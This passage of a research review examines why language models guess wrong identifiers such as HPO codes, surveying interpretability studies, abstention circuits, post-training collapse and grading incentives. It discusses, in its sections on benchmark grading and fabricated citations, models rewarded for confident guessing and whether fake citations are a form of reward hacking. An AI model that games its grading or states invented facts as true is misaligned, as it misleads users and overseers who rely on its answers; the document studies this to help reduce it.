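where p(i) is the frequency of token i in the training text. If one token is 100 times as frequent as another, c = 0.5 multiplies the odds in its favour by 10, and c = −0.5 divides them by 10.

To find these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron in the last layer at its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the measurement but restored the part of the logits that corresponds to token frequency. If most of the effect disappeared, the neuron had worked mainly through frequency. This was true of some neurons, and fixing them also changed how far the model's output was from the unigram distribution. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

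They also compared this distance with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over tokens. The less confident the Pythia model was, the closer its output was to the unigram distribution. This correlation is consistent with the model falling back on token frequencies when it is unsure, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The unigram distribution is itself spread over many tokens, so flattening a sharp prediction brings it closer to that distribution even without any preference for common tokens.

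When the activation of one token frequency neuron, number 417 in layer 23, rises, the model's output moves closer to the unigram distribution and becomes less confident, even though the neuron's weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies, and that the neuron partly corrects this bias.

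*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes the pull towards the unigram distribution as a single direction in the matrix that converts the network's final vector into logits. Frequency neurons push the vector along this direction or against it. The direction is spread over many coordinates, and none dominates in any of the models, so switching off one neuron would probably leave most of the bias in place.

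Another group, entropy neurons, changes the model's confidence but rarely its first choice. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that these neurons have large weights but hardly affect the logits directly. They lengthen the final vector in directions that the logits barely depend on. A normalization step then shrinks the vector to a standard size, which brings the logits closer together. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first is 7.4 times as probable as the second. If the logits shrink to 2 and 1, the first is still more probable, but only by a factor of 2.7. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons can affect how often a wrong code appears when a model samples its answers, but they would seldom change which code greedy decoding returns.

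### Common tokens do not make a common identifier

A pull towards common tokens does not by itself make the model write a common HPO code. After "HP:", the model has to write digits, so the overall frequency of commas and "the" hardly matters. The pull would then favour groups of digits that are common in all kinds of text, including in years, prices and page numbers, and these may not be the groups that are common in HPO codes.

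Suppose a model has written "HP:000" and the next token is either 125, which leads towards seizure (HP:0001250), or 100. Based on the HPO codes in its training text, the model has learned that 125 is three times as likely as 100. But 100 is 20 times as common as 125 in text as a whole. A pull with c = 0.5 multiplies the odds in favour of 100 by the square root of 20, or about 4.5, which makes 100 about 1.5 times as likely as 125. The pull towards a common token has therefore moved the model away from the most common code, possibly to a code that doesn't exist.

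Frequency fallback depends on a different kind of frequency, which is how often each group of digits follows "HP:" and any digits already written. Any base model learns some of these frequencies when it learns to predict the next token, and it can use them without token frequency neurons. The closest evidence is Saynova and colleagues' finding that guesses depend on late layers at the end of the prompt, but it comes from questions about ordinary facts.

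When asked for Uberon codes, the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia used only 30 different strings. A direct test of the token frequency neurons' role would be to repeat the questions with those neurons held at their average activation. If the same few codes came back, the neurons could not be the main cause of the repetition. Stolfo and colleagues measured the neurons' effects on next-token prediction in running text, so their results don't show whether the neurons are the main cause here.

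### Features that recognize a name

None of this explains why a chatbot that can say "I don't know" guesses instead. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found part of the answer in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vector into a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active for one group but not the other. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One feature in Gemma 2 2B responded to two made-up names, "Michael Joordan" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

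To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers altered them in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question. Changing the network's weights so that the model could no longer produce this feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect on refusals, but in one case it led the model to invent details about a nonexistent basketball player called Wilson Brown.

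The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were also about twice the size of the vector they were added to, so the features may have less influence in normal use.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore seems to link refusal to a signal already present in the base model. This may explain why a base model can distinguish unfamiliar names internally and still guess.

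The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Some parts of the network retrieve details about a name by attending to it, and they attended to it less when the researchers strengthened this feature. A model that wrongly treats a name as unknown could therefore have trouble retrieving a fact it has stored.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that favours declining is on by default, and features for known entities switch it off. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates these features, so the model answers. The circuit stays on when the question is about "Michael Batkin", an unknown person, and the model declines. The researchers could make the model answer that Batkin plays chess by activating the "known answer" features.

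The same thing can happen without any intervention when the model recognizes a name but lacks the relevant fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one of the most famous deep learning papers, which he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The paper it named was both famous and on the right topic, so the error could reflect frequency, similarity or both.

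Identifiers should be especially prone to this error, because HPO terms are far more common in medical papers than their codes. A model could easily recognize a term and switch off its default refusal without having memorized the code. It might decline more readily when the term itself is unfamiliar, which would fit reports that ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes described less common terms that way. Nobody seems to have examined these features while a model answers questions about codes. Even if they do cause this error, that would explain why the model guesses but not why it gives a particular code.

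A signal about the particular answer would be more useful than one about the name. Ferrando and colleagues found a candidate in the chat version of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Just before the model answered, one feature was more active on average when the answer would be wrong. In ordinary text, this feature responds to statements like "the cause of the fire is still under investigation." Given one right and one wrong answer, it would be more active for the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

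### Early commitment and late correction

A model can answer even when it has a signal that it should abstain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) traces how this happens in ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters each. The study used three datasets, each mixing answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definite answer, and others refer to a text that lacks the necessary information.

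They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token:

Δ = (highest logit of any token that starts an answer) − (highest logit of any token that starts an abstention)

The model leans towards answering if Δ is zero or more, and towards abstaining if Δ is negative. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, so the strongest answering token was about 26 times as probable as the strongest abstaining one.

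The sign of Δ matched what the models did in their full responses 97.6% of the time. This supports the earlier argument that the first token largely determines whether a model abstains.

Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had information about which questions they could not answer. But Δ still favoured answering on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

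To find the parts of the network responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to increase the difference in Δ between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them. They call the components whose gates resisted the commit-abstain circuit, which contained 2% to 12% of the components, depending on the model.

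Components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that promote abstention. For the first 80% of the layers, the running total of their contributions favoured answering, even on questions where the model finally abstained. On those questions, the total then fell sharply. When the model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the network, then fell too little to favour abstention.

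The two labels simplify what the components do. Removing the components that promote answering caused far more switches from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%), the opposite of what one would expect from their label. It also made the models much worse at distinguishing the two kinds of question. These components apparently both push towards an answer and carry information about whether a question is answerable.

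Nguyen and colleagues also amplified each group of components up to threefold. In another experiment, they trained a small additional network to read the circuit's activity and decide whether the model should answer. The table shows the average error rates. The starting rate for unanswerable questions is slightly higher than the 27% they first measured.

| | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
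|---|---|---|
| Original models | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Answer-promoting components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |
| Decision by the added network | 12.7% | about 24.5% |

Amplification reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while the added network reduces both and raises the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%. A network of the same size that took its input from randomly chosen components outside the circuit was correct only about 69% of the time, so the gain depends on the circuit.

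The 24.5% is calculated from the other published averages, which imply that half of the questions were unanswerable. Most of the improvement therefore came from the models declining fewer answerable questions. They still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable ones.

The study's definition of a good decision also doesn't suit identifiers. A question about the code for palmar pits is answerable because the code exists, even if the model never learned it. The added network learned to recognize questions with no available answer, so it might well let the model answer this one. Nguyen and colleagues state that their work doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions. Their account of a weak, late correction could still apply to identifiers, but testing this would require labels based on which codes each model can recall.

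### When the right answer loses to another

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) give a different account of wrong answers, in which the right answer is available but the model gives another one. They asked Qwen and Llama models trivia questions and, for each question, added up the first-token probabilities of all tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. This total was at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of the chat models' wrong answers, depending on the model.

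One reason a model can pick the wrong answer is that the right one may have several names, which split its probability. When the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral, a model gave probabilities of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.131 to "C" and 0.115 to "St", all of which begin names for the cathedral. Together they were more likely than "Mos", which begins a different answer and had a probability of 0.312. But greedy decoding picks the most likely single token, so it chose "Mos".

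The range of 16% to 47% probably overstates how often the model had the right answer. In about 80% of these cases, the model's first token was correct but the rest of its answer was wrong, such as "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model gave a high probability to Adam Smith, because it may reflect Adam Levine instead. The stricter cases, in which the first token was also wrong, made up only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

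In those stricter cases, Yeom and colleagues found that the most probable correct token had an average probability of 0.26 in one Qwen model, compared with 0.78 when the model answered correctly. They take this as evidence that spreading probability over several forms causes errors. But part of the gap is unavoidable, because when a wrong token is the most probable, every correct token must have a probability below 0.5. In larger chat models, the probability of the right answer was usually concentrated on one form, and a wrong answer was more probable.

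HPO codes have only one standard form, so spelling variants can't explain errors in them. The first-token measure would also be useless, because "HP" begins both the right code and every wrong one. The comparison would have to be made where two codes diverge, which for seizure (HP:0001250) and ataxia (HP:0001251) is the last digit. If a model asked about ataxia gave the final 1 a substantial probability but wrote 0, it would have produced a more familiar code even though the right one was a likely alternative. But similarity could also explain that error, since the two conditions are related.

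## How model size and instruction tuning change the response to uncertainty

When a model lacks an answer and doesn't abstain, what it writes depends on its size and training. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) sorted these responses, which they call fallback behaviours, into three kinds. In sequence repetition, the model repeats something it has already written in the same answer. In degenerate text, it varies a pattern, for example by restating earlier facts in new words. In hallucination, it states something new that is plausible but false.

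The study's definition of hallucination would include frequency fallback, near neighbours and invented identifiers, so its results can't distinguish between them. They can show when a model starts producing new wrong answers instead of repeating old ones.

### Lists that run out of answers

Ivgi and colleagues made uncertainty unavoidable by asking models for more facts than exist. Their main test has 95 trivia questions with short, well-known answers. One prompt is "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by "1.", although the rings have only five. They also used 100 list questions based on Wikipedia and a version of those questions with invented subjects, such as 25 manga by a nonexistent artist, Haru Tanemura. Another test used biographies of 125 people of varying fame.

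When asked for 25 planets in the solar system, one model listed the eight real ones, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and filled the remaining 12 places by cycling through the last four names. A program labelled the first appearance of each name as correct or hallucinated and every later appearance as a repetition, so this list contains 8 correct answers, 5 hallucinations and 12 repetitions. Degenerate text is harder to count, so the main results compare only repetition and hallucination.

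The models came from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and most tests used greedy decoding. Pythia gives the cleanest comparison of sizes because its eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same text.

### Larger models repeat less and hallucinate more

As the Pythia models got larger, they gave more correct answers and more hallucinated ones, and they repeated themselves less. The shift from repetition to hallucination is clearest on questions about invented subjects, because these have no correct answers. Hallucinations made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% of those from larger models. In a list of 25 answers, that is a rise from about four different wrong answers to more than seven. None of the Pythia models abstained.

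More training had a similar effect. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly repeated itself. Later in training, it gave more correct answers and more hallucinations.

Instruction tuning also reduced repetition and increased hallucination on average. The change was small in Dolly, an instruction-tuned version of Pythia, and much larger in OLMo and Llama, which had more of this training. Llama 3 70B was an exception. Its instruction-tuned version gave fewer facts of every kind because it often ended the list early or changed the subject. The share of hallucinations among those facts was about the same as before tuning or slightly higher.

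A model can hallucinate more without making more mistakes, because new errors can take the place of repetitions. If a model is asked for 25 answers and gets eight right, the other 17 will be repetitions or new errors unless it stops early. Larger models give more new errors, which are harder for a reader to notice than repetitions. Ivgi and colleagues found the same trend when they removed the number 25 from the prompt, so asking for a long list doesn't fully explain it.

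Ivgi and colleagues tried prompts that encouraged the models to stop. They showed the base models three short lists that ended once the correct answers ran out. Llama 2 and Llama 3 then often moved on to another topic, but Pythia and OLMo did so only slightly more than before. The instruction-tuned models continued to hallucinate even when told to list only facts they were sure of.

### Within one answer, the order reverses

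Within a single list, models almost always gave their correct answers first, then hallucinated, and finally repeated themselves. Ivgi and colleagues compared this order with random orderings and found the pattern far stronger than chance for every model and dataset they tested (p < 10⁻⁸).

Part of this pattern follows from the labelling, because a name can't count as a repetition until it has already appeared. But the labelling doesn't force correct answers to come before hallucinations, so that order suggests that models produce the answers they have learned best first, then weaker associations as those run out.

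The biographies declined more gradually. Ivgi and colleagues divided the number of different tokens in a text by its length. For Wikipedia articles on well-known people, this figure nearly always stayed above 0.6 for the first 512 tokens. For the weaker models' biographies of the same people, it fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* finds that newer open reasoning models still often loop, repeating the same text, at low temperature. Larger models loop less, but small models trained on the output of larger ones loop a lot, even when the larger ones rarely do. In an artificial graph navigation task, when the step that made progress was hard to learn, the models gave more probability to an easy step that led in a circle. This resembles frequency fallback, but the loops came from the task rather than from common strings in the training text.

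### What random sampling changes

The models in *From Loops to Oops* repeated themselves less and hallucinated more with random sampling than with greedy decoding. Raising the temperature and sampling from a wider range of tokens each had this effect. Larger models still hallucinated more than smaller ones.

Sampling breaks loops because a small chance of leaving at each token adds up. If a model stuck in a loop gives the loop's next token a probability of 0.99 each time, greedy decoding will never leave the loop, while sampling has a 63% chance of leaving it within 100 tokens. The model then has to write something new, and if it has already used up the correct answers, the new entry will probably be wrong.

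Sampling should affect identifiers similarly, replacing one repeated code with many different wrong ones, as in the mixture model's worked example. In both cases, sampling makes the errors more varied without adding knowledge. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* similarly describes a higher temperature as a stopgap for reasoning models that reduces loops but doesn't correct what the model failed to learn.

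### What the ordering implies for identifiers

Repeating an earlier part of an answer is different from reusing a string that was common in training. In the list of planets, the model could copy "Vesta" from a few lines above. A model asked a single question about palmar pits has no earlier code to copy, so if it answers HP:0001250, the code must come from training. The study therefore offers an analogy for frequency fallback but doesn't test it directly.

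Ivgi and colleagues looked for text copied from the training data and found nothing longer than a few tokens, apart from stock phrases such as "public static void main" from computer code. However, they searched for matches of 8 and 16 tokens, which are longer than an HPO code, and they didn't measure how common the hallucinated names were. Astronomers once classed the asteroids Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno as planets, so these errors could reflect either similarity or old text that calls them planets.

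The results on ontology codes show a similar pattern. Pythia-12B reused a few codes for thousands of labels, while GPT-4 gave a much wider range of wrong codes. The 2026 frontier models also gave many different wrong SNOMED CT codes, including nonexistent ones. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size or instruction tuning, because the tasks and prompts differ and the newer models' developers haven't published their training data.

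Size alone also doesn't determine the response to uncertainty. Pythia-12B, the largest model in its family, hallucinated more varied answers on trivia than the smaller Pythia models, but it used only 30 codes for more than 15,000 anatomical terms. It had probably memorized thousands of names of colours, planets and films, but very few Uberon codes. A model may need to have memorized many strings of the right type before it can give varied wrong answers, and even a large model can have memorized too few from an obscure vocabulary.

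If a test asks for many codes in one prompt, a model might repeat an earlier code towards the end of a long list, which could look like a preference for a code that was common in training. Asking for one code per prompt avoids this problem.

### Post-training narrows the range of answers

Ivgi and colleagues found that instruction tuning makes a single long answer less repetitive. But post-training tends to make a model's answers more alike when someone asks it the same question several times. Researchers often call this mode collapse, because the output concentrates on one or a few typical answers.

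In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced this effect through 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and factual questions, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think versions learn to reason before answering, and the Instruct versions answer directly. RL-Zero skips the first two stages of post-training.

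| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety in the first stage, when it learned from reasoning traces written by two other models. The Instruct model learned from more sources and lost less variety at that stage, but its training started from the first Think version, which complicates the comparison. Turning off Think's written reasoning didn't bring the variety back, so the loss was in the model's weights.

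Some of this narrowing is useful, because a model that is right more often gives fewer of the wrong answers that add variety. On one set of arithmetic problems, Think got 93% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss in variety remained on a set of programming tasks, and 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions. Most of the loss on the formatting test was therefore a loss of variety among correct answers.

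In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) studied models that learn to produce new valid strings from examples of valid ones. They proved that, for most collections of possible languages, a broad class of these models can't both cover every valid string and avoid invalid ones, however many examples they see. This tension between variety and accuracy disappears if the training also includes examples labelled as invalid, which post-training could supply.

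The theorem concerns infinite languages, but a registry is finite. The theorem also doesn't require a string to answer a particular question, which matters for identifiers because a model could avoid inventing codes by always giving the same real one.

### Why one answer becomes typical

A common explanation for the narrowing is typicality bias, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as human raters' systematic preference for familiar text over new alternatives. A model trained on their choices learns to favour typical answers too. One remedy is to ask the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then draw one at random.

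Typicality bias probably has little direct effect on codes. A rater may find one joke more familiar than another, but few raters would recognize HP:0001250 or prefer it to HP:0010610. Raters might, however, prefer a confident answer to "I don't know", which would encourage guessing but would not favour any particular code.

The examples used in post-training can also make a string typical. Language models often give story characters the same few names, such as Elara and Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced the recurring pairing of Elias with a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Here the model repeats a string that was common in its post-training examples, though no name in a story is wrong.

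### Whether factual guesses narrow too

Most of this evidence comes from requests with many acceptable answers, but some of it concerns facts. The Think version of Olmo 3 lost 79% of its variety on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and grouped similar answers together. All ten fell into one group for 28.5% of questions with the chat version of Qwen3-14B, compared with 1.0% with the base model.

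The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The same figure was 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model. In one series of models that Liu followed through post-training, it rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after training on preference pairs. The method groups answers by shared word pairs, so it may exaggerate the contrast with base models, which can give the same answer and then ramble differently.

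When all ten answers agree, repeated sampling can't show whether they are right. Agreement is a better guide to correctness in base models than in instruction-tuned ones. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models from four families the same questions many times and found the most common answer to each. When a base model gave the same short answer in about 70% of samples, that answer was right about 70% of the time. The two rates no longer matched after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, or when models reasoned before answering.

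A base model can be well calibrated in this sense and still show frequency fallback. Suppose 4% of the HPO codes in its training text are the code for seizure, and the model gives that code a 4% probability whenever it has no other information. This matches the training text, where the guess would be right about 4% of the time. But on a test with one question for each of the almost 19,000 terms, the same guess would be wrong on every question except the one about seizure.

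Post-training could turn such a small lead into a near certainty. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that had to choose at random among equally likely options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. The gap in logits sometimes exceeded 14, which makes one option over a million times as likely as another, and about 1,100 times as likely even at a temperature of 2. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that this collapse onto one option gets worse at every stage of post-training.

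Making a random choice is like guessing an unknown code, since in both cases the model has no reason to favour one option. If the same collapse affected codes, a chatbot could keep giving one wrong code even when it samples its answers. The limited evidence on identifiers and dates doesn't show this. GPT-3.5 gave more varied codes for rare Gene Ontology labels when Bombieri and colleagues raised the temperature, and DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked three times for the same unknown birthday.

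Researchers could use Olmo 3 to test directly whether post-training strengthens frequency fallback, because its training data and the models from each stage are public. They could ask every version for the same rare codes at temperature 1 and count how often each wrong code appears in the original training text and in the post-training examples. If post-training does strengthen the fallback, a few codes that are common in that data should make up a growing share of the wrong answers from one stage to the next.

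## Training models to say that they do not know

Post-training can make "I don't know" a model's typical answer to a question, depending on what developers reward and which examples they train on. Several experiments vary the rewards or the examples and count how many wrong answers and how many right answers disappear.

### Why a guess scores better than an abstention

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes hallucination to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Some answer always has a chance of being right, so abstaining never gives the best expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth grades replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply that contains factual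 errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, gives the final version of the argument. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, designs and training methods, which is enough to favour models that guess, even if the models are never trained on the benchmarks themselves.

The classic remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can expect this score if it answers:

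p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The result is above zero only if p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that is 4% confident in a code scores 0.04 points on average by guessing, which beats abstaining. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong code, guessing scores 0.04 − 0.96 = −0.92 on average. The break-even penalty is 0.04/0.96, or about 0.042, so a penalty of 0.05 points would make abstaining the better choice.

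Right-or-wrong grading can also favour a particular guess, because the best guess is always the most probable answer. If codes came up in test questions as often as they do in medical papers, a model with no memory of the right code would score best by giving the most common one, so the grading would reward frequency fallback. A test with one question per HPO term would not give the common code this advantage.

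### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead.

Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini and added a condition in which they prompted the models to make their best guess, explaining that only right answers earn credit.

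| SimpleQA, 4,326 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

An added instruction to guess removed almost all of GPT-5-mini's abstentions, and the model answered another 61.7% of the questions. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. If a right answer earned one point and an abstention earned none, a penalty of just over a tenth of a point per wrong answer would have made abstaining the better choice.

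The same article tests four larger models, which Kalai and colleagues queried in February 2026. The upper half of the table shows the models' ordinary answers. For the lower half, each model answered twice and then judged whether the answers agreed, and a disagreement counted as an abstention. The shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a percentage point.

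| SimpleQA | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 71% | 49% | 49% | 37% |
| Wrong | 28% | 44% | 47% | 30% |
| No answer | 1% | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Right, with check | 61% | 42% | 36% | 34% |
| Wrong, with check | 9% | 14% | 15% | 20% |
| No answer, with check | 30% | 44% | 49% | 46% |

In early-2026 figures, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave about the same number of wrong answers. Gemini got far more questions right but answered nearly all the others wrongly, while Claude abstained on about half of the questions it didn't get right. Developers have released stronger models since.

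The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered accuracy in all four models, so developers who compete on accuracy have a reason not to use it. Like any test of agreement, it can't catch an error that appears in both attempts.

Telling the models how their answers would be scored also helped. When the prompt offered half a point for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, just as a one-point penalty for wrong answers does, GPT-5's net score (right minus wrong) rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the prompt offered 0.75 or 0.9 points, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

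### Fabricated citations as a test of the argument

The grading argument explains why a developer might end up with a model that guesses, but it doesn't show that rewards caused the guessing in any actual model. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate the effect of incentives from that of ignorance, using 12 versions of open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They came from three series, each running from a base model through the successive stages of post-training. Citations are a useful test case because a citation, like an identifier, is supposed to refer to exactly one thing.

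The 900 questions concerned US court cases, scientific papers and medical papers. A third of them asked about well-known works, a third about real but obscure ones, and a third about works that don't exist. Naboulsi reasoned that ignorance alone should produce similar behaviour on obscure and nonexistent works, since a model can't supply details of either. If training rewards fabrication, fabrication should increase most steeply for the obscure works over the stages of post-training. Naboulsi registered this prediction before collecting any answers.

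Fabrication rose from 4.8% of responses about obscure works in the base models to 56.7% at the end of post-training. But it rose about as fast for well-known works, so the registered prediction failed. Part of the overall rise occurred because base models seldom cite anything. Only 5% of responses from the OLMo 2 base model contained a citation, compared with 76% from the finished version.

Most of the increase came in the first stage of post-training, when models imitate example dialogues, and it leveled off during preference training and reinforcement learning. Imitation training does not reward lucky guesses, so this result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning on graded answers is the main cause of guessing, at least in these models. The result is compatible with the broader argument, because developers may choose example dialogues with benchmark scores in mind.

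Prompts had a large effect as well. Asking for at least two citations raised fabrication from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models but lowered it from 9% to under 1% in the base models. A request for a long answer, with no mention of sources, raised fabrication much less. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may result from reward but that plain instruction-following could explain the same results. Another prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. It reduced the share of responses with a citation to 32%, from 68% for the plain question, but the models almost never abstained outright. They mostly answered without citing anything, an option they don't have when a question asks for a code.

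### Replacing one default with another

If models learn from example dialogues to guess, different examples should change that habit. Kang and colleagues tested this in their fine-tuning experiments on Llama 2 7B, where the model's guesses drifted towards B and C, or towards "I don't know", depending on how unfamiliar training questions were labelled.

They judged familiarity by the base model's own performance. For each trivia question, they drew 12 answers from it before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. Fine-tuning can easily attach the right answer to a question the base model half knows. For the unfamiliar questions there is little to build on, and the cheapest way to reduce the training error is to learn one response that does reasonably well on all of them:

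P_unf = the P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ) over the unfamiliar examples

Here sᵢ is the training signal for example i, L is the loss, and P is a single distribution over responses that ignores the question. P_unf is the optimal constant solution again, but calculated only over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. If those examples are labeled with correct answers, P_unf is a spread of plausible answers, which are usually wrong for any new question. Labeling them "I don't know" instead makes P_unf put all its probability on that response.

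The same should hold for reinforcement learning, where the best response for a model that doesn't know the answer is the one with the highest average reward. In one experiment, Llama 2 earned 2 points for a right answer to a four-option question and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess was worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. As the questions became less familiar, the model increasingly guessed in the version where abstaining also lost 3 points, and increasingly abstained in the version where abstaining scored 0.

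This is the closest evidence that post-training can swap one default for another. Pericharla and colleagues' fine-tuning paired real codes with terms whose codes Llama 3.1 8B could hardly ever recall. The same evidence suggests that such training would strengthen the model's tendency to answer with a code, and that its most frequent wrong codes would come partly from the fine-tuning set.

Reward models score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. When a reward model can't check a claim, its score tends towards the scores of the unfamiliar examples in its training data. Kang and colleagues trained one on texts by GPT-3.5, some of which contained true facts that the reward model couldn't verify, and it learned to score unfamiliar claims too highly. They trained another on texts by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. Subjects unfamiliar to this reward model were also unfamiliar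 to Llama 2 7B, so the texts about them were mostly wrong and had low scores.

| Share of stated facts that were true | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, GPT-3.5 texts | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, own texts | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the more cautious scorer produced at least as many true facts as the model given ordinary fine-tuning, so the gain came from leaving out false ones. A similar problem could arise with identifiers. A reward model that has never memorized the code for palmar pits can't distinguish the correct code from a wrong one, such as HP:0010610 from HP:0001250. If it scores unfamiliar codes highly, training will encourage the model being trained to keep producing them.

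### A token that means "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, went back to next-token prediction. They added a new token, [IDK], to the vocabulary of existing base models and trained them further on a billion tokens of ordinary text, without any questions or labels. Normally, the training target gives all the probability to the token that actually comes next. When the model preferred some other token, they moved part of the target to [IDK]. The share they moved was

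u = ½ · (1 − p_right / p_top)

where p_right is the probability the model gave the correct token and p_top is the probability of its favourite. If the correct token had 0.1 and the favourite 0.4, u is 0.375, and the target becomes 62.5% correct token and 37.5% [IDK]. When the model's favourite was correct, u was zero, and an extra penalty discouraged any probability on [IDK].

Because u never exceeds a half, [IDK] can't have a higher target probability than the correct token in any single example. It can still become the model's most likely output when the model can't tell many examples apart. Across a thousand unknown codes, the correct digits vary while [IDK] is in every target, so a model guessing blindly would output [IDK].

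The next table shows the results for Mistral 7B, calculated from the published precision and recall. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues discarded the original model's answers when the first token had a low probability.

| Mistral 7B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, original | 35.5% | 64.5% | 0% |
| PopQA, confidence cut-off | 20.6% | 11.3% | 68.1% |
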